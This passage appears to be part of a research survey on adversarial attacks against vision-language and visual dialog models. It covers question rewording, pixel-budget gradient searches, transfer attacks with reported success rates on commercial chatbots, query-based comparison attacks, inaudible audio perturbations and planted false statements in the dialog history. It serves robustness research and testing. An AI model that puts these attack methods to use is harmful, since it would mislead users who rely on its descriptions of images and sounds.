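Paraphrase methods allow changes that word substitution can't make, such as turning "Is there a pneumothorax?" into "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", though a doctor might use either. Morris and colleagues name two early examples from 2018. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed "semantically-equivalent adversarial rules", and Iyyer and colleagues generated paraphrases with machine-translation systems. A paraphrase by definition keeps the meaning, and these methods don't require it to share most of its letters with the original sentence.

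A rule applies the same rewrite to every question that fits a pattern, so it can reveal a systematic weakness. In Yu and Rieser's study, BERT-Attack had to find each spelling change separately. A single rule that replaced "color" with "colour" could have tested every question containing that word at once. A developer could act on that result more easily than on a list of isolated failures.

Most recent studies instead use a large language model to rewrite the whole question, which makes it harder to ensure that the meaning stays the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. A language model then checked whether both versions asked for the same information, and a separate program checked whether each implied the other. In a sample of about 1,250 pairs, people agreed with the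 result in 92% to 98% of cases.

Less strict procedures are more likely to change a statement's meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite statements about scientific figures and tables or add a word to them. Four researchers judged only 81.8% of the sampled results to be consistent with the originals, and they often disagreed about which ones were not. Some of the rewrites were meant to make the statement more cautious, which is more likely to change its meaning than ordinary paraphrasing.

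### Rewording tests of current models

The models in Yu and Rieser's 2023 study only ranked ready-made answers, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current vision-language models. Tests from 2025 and 2026 also differ in method. They mostly use rewordings written without regard to the tested model's answers, whereas TextFooler and BERT-Attack choose words that lower the score of the right answer. A targeted search might therefore find more failures than these tests report.

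The best available figure for how often rewording a question about an everyday picture makes a model lose a correct answer comes from *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025). They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model, with ten rewordings per question. The model gave the same answer to every version of 67% of the questions, and 85% of these stable answers were correct, so it was both stable and correct on about 57% of all questions. It answered about 79% of the original questions correctly, so at least one rewording made it lose the correct answer on about 22% of all questions, or more than a quarter of those it had answered correctly.

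That share may overstate the problem for ordinary use. The questions came from NaturalBench, which was designed to be difficult for such models. Another language model wrote the rewordings, so some may have changed the meaning. The share also counts an answer as lost even if just one of ten rewordings changes it, while most users ask a question only once.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) shows that measured consistency depends on whether rewordings are compared with the original one at a time or all together. The study asked three open models about an object's colour in eight ways, such as "What color is this?" and "Identify the color". On average, the answer to a single rewording matched the answer to the original question in 93.9% of cases, but all eight answers matched in only 81.7%. If the changes had been independent, all eight would have matched in about 64% of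 cases. The changes therefore seem to be concentrated in some pictures or objects, for which many wordings change the answer. Larger models were not always more consistent. InternVL-26B's answers matched its answer to the original wording only 80% of the time on average.

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when rewording changes many individual answers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, tested four systems, one of them without image input, on multiple-choice questions about tissue samples. Paraphrasing had no measurable effect on accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of the answers. If a rewording leaves accuracy unchanged, as many answers must go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so at most half of the changed answers can be lost correct ones. *MMPCBench* (2026) reports that average scores, including those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro,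 differed by less than three percentage points across three prompt styles, but this does not show how many individual answers changed. Neither does Wu and colleagues' finding that rewriting caused no significant loss of accuracy in most of 11 open models.

Faghih and colleagues propose measures that avoid this problem. One is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong in most rewordings. Another is worst-case accuracy over the tested wordings, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. They applied these measures to 13 models that received only text. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions, the original answer and the majority answer differed in whether they were correct.

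### Which rewordings do most damage?

The kind of rewording seems to matter as much as the choice of model. In *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), nine vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6% to 8% of answers, and restructuring the sentence changed 10% to 15%. Changes such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" changed 25% to 35% of answers. A test that only substitutes words would miss the rewordings that changed the most answers. However, "any sign of" arguably sets a lower bar than "is there", so a changed answer may be reasonable in borderline cases.

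Sentence similarity barely predicted these failures. The average cosine similarity was 0.966 for rewordings that changed the model's answer and 0.969 for those that did not. A similarity threshold may help testers exclude rewordings that alter the meaning, but they cannot use it to predict which acceptable rewordings are likely to cause a failure.

The overall rates in *PSF-Med*, which ranged from 3% to 37%, are hard to interpret because the paper defines a failure as a question for which at least one rewording changes the answer, but labels its main results as rates per rewording. Its figures for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, 19.3% and 22.8%, come from the 500 questions that caused the most changes across models, so little can be concluded from them about ordinary questions.

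A model that ignores the picture may give the same answer to every version of a question, so stable answers are not necessarily a good sign. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with plain grey images, Google's medical model MedGemma-27B gave the same answer in 85.0% of cases. Rewording the questions changed only 9.4% of its answers. The smaller MedGemma-4B kept fewer of its answers without the X-rays (66.4%) but changed more of them under rewording (18.2%). Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme case in SlideChat, which answered 74.82% of questions correctly with the tissue image and 74.41% without it.

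Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, used four equivalent prompts to ask whether a patient's X-ray and clinical text indicated an abnormality. They measured agreement between the answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two of the stronger models were fairly consistent, with GPT-5 scoring 0.753 and 0.947 in two experiments and Gemini 3 Pro scoring 0.762 and 0.964. If a model calls half the cases abnormal, these values mean that two prompts lead to the same answer in about 88% of cases in the first experiment and 97% to 98% in the second. But both models were as accurate with the clinical text alone as with the text and X-ray together, so part of their consistency may come from relying on the text.

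A targeted search would be hard to run on current models, because TextFooler and BERT-Attack need a score for the right answer and a chat service may return only text. Wu and colleagues estimated such a score by asking each question ten times and counting the answers. A tester could do the same for every deletion and replacement, but this would take ten times as many queries.

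## How are images and sounds altered so that the model misreads them and people do not?

With white-box access, a tester can calculate how every colour value in a picture affects the model's answer. The tester can then search for a harmful change without the trial and error that words require.

### The search within a pixel budget

Let x be the picture, q the question with the earlier conversation, and δ the change that the tester adds to the picture. An untargeted search away from the right answer y has this goal:

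minimise P(y | x + δ, q), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

A targeted search towards a wrong answer t has this one:

maximise P(t | x + δ, q), with the same limit.

If t is a sentence, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each calculated from the picture, the question and the words before it. Testers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

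Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large neural network, so testers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each colour value, that shows how quickly the model's score rises or falls as that value increases. At each step, the tester changes every colour value by the same small amount in whichever direction helps the attack. If a value is then more than ε from the original, the tester moves it back until the difference is exactly ε. This correction is called projection.

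A toy picture with only three colour values, 120, 60 and 200, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model calculates the score

S = 0.03x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.01x₃ − 2.9

and answers "train" if S is negative and "bus" if it is positive. For the original picture S is −0.30, so the answer is "train". The gradient is (0.03, −0.05, 0.01), which means that raising the first and third values and lowering the second favours "bus". With a step of 3 and a budget of 4, the search takes two steps:

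- The first step gives (123, 57, 203) and S = −0.03. The answer is still "train".
- The second step would give (126, 54, 206), but every value would then be 6 away from the original. The projection brings them back to (124, 56, 204), where S = 0.06 and the answer is "bus".

A real picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so tiny effects from each can add up to a large one. If each value changed the score by only 0.00001 per colour step, moving them all by 4 steps in the right directions would change the score by about 6. Moving them by 4 steps in random directions would typically change it by less than 0.02, because most of the effects would cancel. This is much of the reason a search for the right directions does so much more damage than random noise of the same size.

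In a real network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the tester has to recalculate it at every step. The search can get stuck before it reaches the most damaging change.

### Early attacks on captions and answers

The first attacks on models that combine pictures and language date from 2017 and 2018 and assumed white-box access. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, tested two programs that answered questions about photographs. Both programs first worked out which parts of the picture mattered for the question, but this did not protect them. In one altered photograph, both programs changed their reading of a sign from "stop" to "one way", and their attention moved from the stop sign to a street sign. The attack succeeded in 94% to 96% of 30,000 combinations of a picture, a question and a chosen wrong answer.

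However, the attack rarely worked unless the chosen answer fit the question. When Xu and colleagues paired questions with answers of the wrong type, such as a number for a question about colour, success fell to 7.8% on one program and 4.6% on the other. The starting picture mattered much less. For nine out of ten question-answer pairs, the attack worked from all 5,000 pictures, and for the tenth it worked from none. The need for a fitting answer would matter little to someone attacking honest users, since a reply that doesn't fit the question would make a user suspicious anyway.

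Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, attacked a program that wrote captions. For 95.8% of 1,000 photographs, they made it produce, word for word, a caption that belonged to a different picture. They did not set a fixed budget. Their search minimised

c · loss + ‖δ‖₂²,

where the loss measures how far the program is from producing the chosen caption. A larger c makes success more likely but allows a bigger change, so they tried several values to find a small one that still worked.

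Chen and colleagues also tested the altered pictures on a second captioning program. The changes that transferred best had a norm of about 22, ten times the average needed to fool the first program. If the photographs were 299 by 299 pixels, the usual size for that program's image component, the typical change per colour value rose from about half a step out of 255 to about five steps. On a standard measure of caption similarity, the second program's output then scored 0.23 against the chosen caption. That was fairly close to the most anyone could expect, because the two programs' captions for the same unaltered photographs scored only 0.30 against each other.

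The early changes were sometimes larger than today's. Xu and colleagues allowed a root-mean-square change of 20, apparently on the usual 255-step scale. Many recent studies use a limit of 16, which rules out a change that large.

### Attacking only the image encoder

A current vision-language model has three main parts. A vision encoder converts the picture into embeddings, a connecting module translates these into a form that the language model can use, and the language model writes the reply. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, calculated gradients only through the encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. Their targeted search starts from the picture x and a second picture z that shows what the model should describe instead. With f as the encoder, it solves

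minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(z)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

If the embeddings of the altered picture are close enough to those of z, the language model describes z. In one example, a model described a military tank as an ambulance.

Chen and colleagues tried a similar shortcut in 2018, and it worked badly. They altered pictures so that the image component of their captioning program chose a wrong label every time, but a word related to that label appeared in at most 34.5% of the captions. Most of the improvement since then is probably because the embeddings contain everything that the language model receives about the picture, while a label is a single word such as "broccoli".

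Zini and colleagues measured the budget on a scale from 0 to 1. Their smallest budget, 0.05, is about 13 on a scale from 0 to 255. They paired 1,000 pictures with random targets and ran 50 search steps on each pair. They then used a separate language model to compare one-sentence descriptions and determine whether the attack had worked.

| Model | Targeted success, ε ≈ 13 | Targeted success, ε = 51 | Untargeted success, ε ≈ 13 |
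|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

An untargeted attack counted as a success if the new description differed in meaning from the description of the original picture, which is a low bar. The targeted results vary much more. Zini and colleagues consider Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but the table gives a reason to doubt this. Every change that fits a budget of 13 also fits a budget of 51, so a larger budget cannot make the best possible attack less successful. Yet success on Phi-3.5-Vision fell slightly as the budget grew, which suggests that the search got stuck and the budget was not what limited it. The search also ran for only fifty steps, and targeted attacks on OpenFlamingo that failed after ten steps mostly worked after thousands.

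### Why an image built on one model can fool another

The companies behind the best-known chatbots do not publish their encoders, so a tester has to build the image on a surrogate model. This is easiest when the surrogate and the tested model share an encoder. According to Zini and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL share one, so a tester could build images on the small version and try them on the large one.

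*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conditions for an attack to transfer between models with different encoders. The change to the image must disturb the other model's encoder, and the disturbance must then carry through the connecting module and the language model and alter the reply. Both conditions are harder to meet if the models rely on different parts of the picture. To measure this, the paper identified each model's most important fifth of the image patches, then divided the number of patches in both models' sets by the number in either set. The overlap between a SigLIP encoder and two CLIP encoders was 0.16 for one and 0.10 for the other. Two randomly chosen fifths would have an overlap of about 0.11, so the encoders agreed little more than chance would predict.

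However, the importance maps may be a poor guide to what a model uses, because altered images often transfer well between models in practice. Most recent methods use CLIP encoders as surrogates. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and a matching text similar embeddings. Many vision-language models contain encoders trained in a similar way, which may be why a change that carries the meaning "ambulance" in one model often carries it in another.

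The basic transfer attack maximises the average cosine similarity between the altered picture and the target picture over several surrogates f₁, …, fₙ:

maximise (1/n) Σⱼ cos(fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(z)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Using several surrogates makes the search less likely to exploit a peculiarity of one encoder. AttackVLM, a method from 2023, helped show that matching a picture to a target picture works better than matching it to a target text. But *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AttackVLM's success rate never exceeded 3% on three current commercial models.

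### Matching small pieces of the picture

At each step, M-Attack, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, takes a random crop from the altered picture and another from the target, and changes the first so that its embedding moves closer to that of the second. Over many steps, crops from all parts of the altered picture have to resemble some part of the target. The changes therefore have to include details of the target, such as its main object, rather than a single pattern that works only when one particular encoder processes the whole picture. M-Attack succeeded on more than 90% of pictures with models such as GPT-4o.

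Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack's search was very inefficient. Where two successive crops overlapped, their gradients had a cosine similarity of almost zero, so each step pushed the shared pixels in a direction unrelated to the previous one. Even with the target crop held fixed, the similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap was less than 80% of the two crops' combined area.

Part of the cause is the encoders' design. The usual type, a vision transformer, divides its input into a fixed grid of square patches. Moving the crop by a few pixels puts different pixels into every patch, which changes how the patches influence one another and therefore the whole gradient. An older type of network without this grid gave much more consistent gradients.

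M-Attack-V2, their improved version, takes several crops of the altered picture at each step and averages the gradients. Suppose the gradient from crop k is μ + ξₖ, where μ is the part common to all crops and ξₖ is the part specific to that crop. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ the average correlation between the specific parts, the average over K crops has a variance of at most

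σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K.

Averaging over 20 crops with a correlation of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.145σ², about a seventh of the variance from one crop, while the common part μ keeps its full size. A change that helps in many crops is also more likely to depend on the picture's content than on the position of one encoder's grid, so it should transfer better.

Cropping the target picture changes the goal of the search, whereas cropping the altered picture only changes which part of it the search adjusts. If a crop of the target shows only background, the search moves toward the wrong content. M-Attack-V2 therefore crops the target only slightly and adds a few other pictures with similar content as extra targets. With these changes, the similarity between successive gradients rose from almost zero to about 0.2.

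### Results on current commercial models

The main test used 100 pairs of source and target pictures and a pixel budget of 16. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of pairs against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues then repeated the test with 1,000 pairs on every model in the table except Claude.

| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
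|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

The larger test gives better estimates, because sampling error can shift a rate of 60% by about ten points either way with 100 pairs but only about three with 1,000. M-Attack-V2's lead of 25 to 29 points on the three GPT-6 models in the larger test is therefore much too big to be chance. Success also depends heavily on the budget, and at a budget of 4 no method worked on more than a fifth of pairs with these models.

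The evidence for the individual improvements is weaker. Leaving out the averaging over crops lowered success from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna and from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra. But M-Attack-V2's success on Luna ranged from 58% to 76% across tests with apparently identical settings, which is a larger difference than leaving out the averaging made.

### How the studies decide that an attack worked

Zhao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether attacks succeeded. The tested model describes the altered picture, and the judge compares this with a description of the target picture and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counts as success. Ineffective attacks rarely reached even this low threshold by chance, since AttackVLM's success rate was close to zero under the same rule.

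The second measure uses keywords that people wrote for each target picture, such as its main subject and setting. It reports the share of replies that match more than a quarter of the keywords, more than half of them, or all of them. For GPT-6 Astra, these shares were 69%, 50% and 20%. The quarter threshold overstates success, because even AttackVLM reached about 14% with pictures that had almost no effect on the model. Far fewer replies matched all the keywords, so the model often picked up only part of the target's content. That may not matter to an attacker who only wants a wrong description, but one who needs a particular detail in the reply would succeed much less often than the 60% suggests.

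The descriptions were judged by GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, and a language model can misjudge a description. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) found that a similar judge, based on GPT-4o, matched human judgement on 93.7% of 300 samples. This supports using a language model as a judge in general, but they didn't test GPT-6.1 Sol in that role.

### Large differences between models and studies

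Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also used a budget of 16, and their attack, VISTA, adds a way to choose which parts of the picture to change. It covers parts of the picture one at a time and records how an open model's description changes. The search then concentrates on the parts that changed the description most when covered. Without sending any queries to the tested models, VISTA succeeded on 93% of pairs with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it used the tested model itself to find the important parts, with 121 queries per picture, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%.

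M-Attack worked on only 9% of pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this study, compared with 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The newer Claude model may be easier to fool with images built using CLIP, perhaps because its encoder is more like the surrogates. The two studies also used different target pictures and surrogates, so the real difference between the models may be smaller. On OpenAI's models, M-Attack's success rate fell from 96% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra. Results from one attack on one version therefore don't show that a company's models are robust.

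### Asking the tested model for directions

A tester can also improve a picture by querying the tested model repeatedly. Earlier methods of this kind need a confidence score, which chat services often do not provide. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) first asked a model to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that a picture contained a dog. Nearly all its ratings were 0, 5 or 95, which was too coarse to show small improvements. Asking the model which of two pictures was less likely to contain a dog worked better. Its answers mostly agreed with its internal scores, and when it chose the worse picture, the two scores were usually close.

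The attack changes a random square of the picture and asks the model to compare the new version with the old one. It keeps the change only if the model picks the new version. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 pictures that every model had recognised correctly. They allowed 1,000 queries per picture and a budget of 32, twice that of the transfer studies. The attack succeeded if the model then answered that the picture did not contain the object.

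Depending on the model, queries alone succeeded on 5% to 51% of pictures and transfer alone on 32% to 93%. Starting from a transferred picture and improving it with queries usually worked best. On Claude Opus 4, for example, queries succeeded on 26% of pictures, transfer on 32% and the combination on 65%. There were only 57 pictures, so each one accounts for almost two percentage points, but the gain from combining the methods is too large to depend on a few pictures.

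Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they compare pictures more reliably. Their results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL fit this explanation well. The attack's success rate rose from 5% on the smallest version to 47% on the largest, and the smallest version always chose the first picture, even when the experimenters swapped the two. But the pattern does not hold for every model. The attack worked on 46% of pictures with the small Claude Haiku 3.5 and 26% with Claude Opus 4, and on more pictures with GPT-4o mini than with the newer GPT-5 mini.

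### Does reasoning help?

M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of pairs with OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers and can zoom in on parts of an image as it does so. Some of o3's responses mentioned suspicious artefacts, and in one case it called the central area uncertain and enlarged it, but its final answer still followed the target picture. More reasoning made little difference with GPT-5, where the attack's success rate was 100% at low effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high.

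Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found somewhat lower rates with VISTA, 81% on o3 and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking, but Claude's rate was only four points higher without extended thinking. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning in text does not change what the encoder passes on. If the embeddings resemble those of an ambulance, the model reasons about an ambulance. Enlarging part of the picture usually enlarges the altered colours too. The remarks about artefacts show that some trace of the alteration reaches the language model, but a user who reads only the final answer would not learn of it.

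### Are black-box image attacks still unlikely?

Yu and Rieser thought black-box attacks on images were very unlikely because of the computation needed during a conversation, but this is no longer a strong argument. Zhao and colleagues measured about 24 seconds per picture for a light version of M-Attack-V2 on a single consumer graphics card. That is too slow to alter a picture unnoticed during a live conversation, but fast enough for a third party who prepares pictures in advance. Transfer attacks are also prepared without querying the tested model, so its provider has no unusual queries to notice beforehand.

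Part of their view still holds. If a user photographs something and immediately asks a chatbot about it, an attacker would have to intercept and alter the picture within seconds, which remains unlikely. An attack that relies only on queries is also slow and easy to notice, since it may send hundreds of nearly identical pictures to the same service. The high success rates come from budgets of 16 or 32, and they don't measure whether people overlook changes of that size. The tests also mostly used requests for a plain description of the picture, and changing the answer to one specific question later in a conversation may be harder.

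### Sounds below the threshold of hearing

The same search works on sound. A recording is a list of numbers, and a tester with white-box access can calculate how changing each one affects the words the model recognises. Jain and colleagues point out that developers often train a multimodal model's encoders on large collections of one kind of input, such as sound alone. The model can then inherit the weaknesses of ordinary audio recognisers, which small changes to the waveform can fool.

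A limit like the pixel budget suits sound badly, because the same faint hiss is obvious in a pause and inaudible under loud speech. Hearing research offers a better one, auditory masking. A loud sound makes quieter sounds inaudible if they have a similar pitch and occur at nearly the same time. Audio compression formats such as MP3 use this effect to discard sounds that listeners would not hear. A tester can use it to hide a change. From the original recording, the tester calculates a masking threshold T(m, h), the loudness below which an added sound at moment m and pitch h should be inaudible. If D(m, h) is the loudness of the change, the search becomes

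maximise P(t | x + δ, q), with D(m, h) ≤ T(m, h) for every m and h.

The change can then be fairly strong under a loud vowel but must be almost silent in a pause. This limit is closer to human perception than ε, which is the same for a clear sky and a dense hedge. It still relies on a model of average hearing, so only a listening test can show whether real listeners miss the change, particularly if they can compare it with the original. Sending the recording through an ordinary messaging service might also remove much of the attack, because compression discards sounds that listeners cannot hear.

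## How does a longer conversation change what fails and what is noticed?

The attacks described so far alter one question, picture or recording, and most of the tests cover only the next answer. In a dialog, the model also processes all earlier turns. These may repeat information that an attack has damaged, which should make failures rarer. But they may also contain false statements, and an altered picture can influence every later reply.

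### Does the conversation history protect a model?

Yu and Rieser attacked the questions put to ten visual dialog models, which differ in the inputs they use. Five belong to the MCA (modular co-attention) family, which Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020) developed in *History for Visual Dialog* to find out how much the earlier conversation matters. All five use the question. MCA-I also uses the image, MCA-H also uses the history (the caption and the earlier questions and answers), and the other three use both.

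The table gives each model's top-1 accuracy, the share of questions for which it ranks the human answer first. The last two columns show the percentage of its original accuracy that each model lost when the word-replacement attacks changed the question.

| Model | Inputs besides the question | Original top-1 accuracy | Loss under BERT-Attack | Loss under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCA-I | Image | 46.6% | 18.0% | 22.5% |
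| MCA-H | History | 45.9% | 12.9% | 14.8% |
| MCA-I-HGQ | Image and history | 50.8% | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| MCA-I-VGH | Image and history | 48.6% | 10.9% | 14.6% |
| MCA-I-H | Image and history | 50.0% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| RvA | Image and history | 49.9% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| P1 | Image, possibly history | 48.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| P1+P2 | Image and history | 41.9% | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| SLG | Image and history | 49.1% | 10.6% | 12.2% |
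| SLG+KT | Image and history | 48.7% | 12.5% | 14.6% |

MCA-I lost the most performance under both attacks. MCA-I-H, which adds a component for the dialog history, lost about half as much under BERT-Attack. Yu and Rieser conclude that history makes models more robust because it contains redundant information. For example, if an attack replaces "stores" with "retailers", the caption still describes a street scene.

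The comparison between MCA-I and MCA-I-H is the best evidence for this conclusion, but it has two weaknesses. Agarwal and colleagues built MCA-I-H by duplicating the image component, so its larger size may account for some of the difference. MCA-I-H's advantage also disappears on the graded score, which gives credit for every suitable answer. After BERT-Attack, MCA-I scored 54.9 and MCA-I-H scored 54.6. MCA-I lost more only because it started higher, at 61.5 compared with 59.6.

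P1 is a more serious problem for the conclusion. Yu and Rieser list it as using only the image, like MCA-I, yet it lost only 10.9% and 12.7% of its accuracy. Under BERT-Attack, P1's accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points and MCA-I-H's by 4.8, a difference of about ten questions in 2,064. Under TextFooler, P1 lost a smaller share of its accuracy than MCA-I-H. If P1 ignores the history, a model can be robust without using it.

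However, P1 may not ignore the dialog history completely. P1 stands for the first principle in *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog*. Qi, Niu and colleagues (2019) argue there that history should help a model interpret the question, for instance by showing what "it" refers to, but should not feed directly into the answer. They removed the history from the final step that combines the model's inputs and left most other parts unchanged. In some of their models, the history could still influence which parts of the picture the model used.

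Another of Yu and Rieser's results suggests that this indirect influence is small. P1+P2 is a version of P1 whose training also allows for the preferences of the people who wrote the answers. When Yu and Rieser altered its history, their measure of its uncertainty did not change. P1 therefore still counts against the conclusion, though not decisively, because it also differs from the MCA models in design. A fair test would compare P1 with an otherwise identical model that feeds the history directly into the answer, but the table doesn't include one.

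History may also make a model look robust for a bad reason. Qi and colleagues found that models with the direct link followed patterns in the earlier conversation, such as favoring answers about as long as the previous ones. When an earlier answer was "yes" but the right answer was now "no", these models still ranked "yes" at position 4.82 on average, compared with 6.63 under P1. A model that follows such patterns depends less on the exact words of the question, so replacing a word does less harm, but this robustness is no more useful than that of a model that ignores the picture.

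### Attacks on the history itself

Yu and Rieser also used BERT-Attack on the history while leaving the current question unchanged, and the top answer hardly ever changed. An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues makes this less surprising. They showed people a picture and a question without the earlier conversation and asked whether they could answer confidently. Of the 885 questions on which at least two of three people agreed, 67% needed only the picture and 11% needed the history. Many of the pronouns that Das and colleagues counted in the questions, such as the "it" in "Is it sunny?", don't refer to anything said earlier.

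Because the answers rarely changed, Yu and Rieser counted an attack on the history as successful if it lowered the probability of the right answer. They then measured how uncertain the model had become, using perplexity. If the model gives the 100 candidate answers the probabilities p₁ to p₁₀₀, perplexity is normally

2^(−Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ).

Perplexity is 1 when one answer has all the probability and 100 when all the answers are equally likely. It rose from 49.5 to 51.9 for MCA-I-H and from 53.2 to 60.0 for MCA-H, which has no image input. The increase for MCA-H was the largest. Two of the eight models tested, MCA-I-VGH and P1+P2, showed no change. Yu and Rieser's printed formula lacks the exponent, so it is safer to rely on the direction of these changes than on their size.

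They interpret the higher uncertainty as confirmation that history increases robustness. But the increase shows only that most of the models use the history and that altering it harms them slightly. It doesn't show that an intact history protects them when somebody alters the question.

In MCA-I-H, 44.9% of the attacks on the history changed the caption. The rest changed earlier questions or answers, but the paper's text and table disagree about which accounted for 30.8% and which for 24.3%. Yu and Rieser infer that the caption is the most informative part of the history. Its share is large for one sentence, since there may be up to nine earlier questions and answers, but it probably overstates the caption's importance. A caption usually has several words that the attack can replace, while an answer such as "No" has none, because "no" is a stop word. Also, when Agarwal and colleagues removed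 the caption from the history, MCA-I-H's graded score fell only from 72.2 to 71.6.

Attacks on the history should do more damage when the question depends on it. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Dialog Must Go On*, using the 97 questions that Agarwal and colleagues had identified as needing the history. Their coreference attack finds words in the history that refer to something in the current question and replaces them with their closest synonyms. Their random-token attack hides 10% to 40% of the words or parts of words in the history and fills the gaps with BERT's guesses.

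They tried both attacks on a basic model trained on dialogs between people, and on an improved model also trained on millions of machine-written questions and answers. The table gives the models' graded scores.

| | No attack | Coreference attack | 10% of history hidden | 20% hidden | 30% hidden | 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 56.55 | 52.60 | 54.69 | 52.86 | 49.41 | 45.04 |
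| Improved model | 59.30 | 55.44 | 57.25 | 55.10 | 52.11 | 48.00 |

The coreference attack lowered the basic model's score by 7%, and hiding 40% of the history lowered it by about 20%. Neither attack searches for the most damaging replacement, so the worst-case scores are probably lower.

The improved model led the basic one by 2.75 points without an attack and by 2.84 points under the coreference attack. Kang and colleagues present the second lead as evidence of robustness, but the extra training made the model better at answering these questions and did almost nothing to reduce the loss from an altered history. The training helped much more against a white-box attack on the image features, tested on the full set of validation dialogs. At that attack's strongest setting, the basic model scored 21.60 and the improved one 45.43.

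In *Evaluation of the Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based Visual Dialog System*, a study from Kyoto University, Yu, Cheng and Chu (2024) repeated the coreference attack on BLIP-2, a vision-language model built around a large language model. The graded score rose from 13.9 to 16.8, and they suggest that synonyms gave the language model additional information. But 13.9 is very low compared with 59.6 for MCA-I-H. BLIP-2 had not been trained on Visual Dialog and ranked the human answer first for only 15.9% of questions, so it had little accuracy to lose. This is probably also why the strongest image attack lowered its score only to 13.5. The study therefore provides little evidence about the robustness of systems that can do the task.

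### False statements in the history

Replacing a word with a good synonym keeps the dialog history true to the picture. When BERT fills a gap, however, it may turn "two dogs" into "three dogs", which contradicts the picture. Such contradictions may cause some of the damage from the random-token attack.

In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied false statements directly, using 4,992 six-turn dialogs about real photographs. They first listed facts about each picture, including its objects, their properties and the relations between them. They then changed one fact, for example by calling a cheetah a leopard or a red object orange, and wrote a dialog in which the false version appears in the third turn. The picture does not change, so neither do the right answers to later questions about it.

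Accuracy collapsed in turns three to five and recovered considerably in turn six, when the user asks the model to look closely at the image again. Jiang and colleagues infer that the model still has the visual information but gives more weight to the growing text of the conversation. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) had already found that false statements in a conversation severely misled models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

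The model may recover partly because a request to look again hints that something said earlier was wrong. The middle turns contain the misleading questions, so the length of the conversation alone can't explain the drop in accuracy.

These results show that redundant information only partly protects a model. An accurate caption can help it answer a badly worded question, but a false sentence can still lead it to a wrong answer when the picture is accurate. Users may also miss the failure. Someone who mistakes a cheetah for a leopard and gets several consistent answers about leopards has no obvious reason to doubt them.

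### A planted answer many turns later

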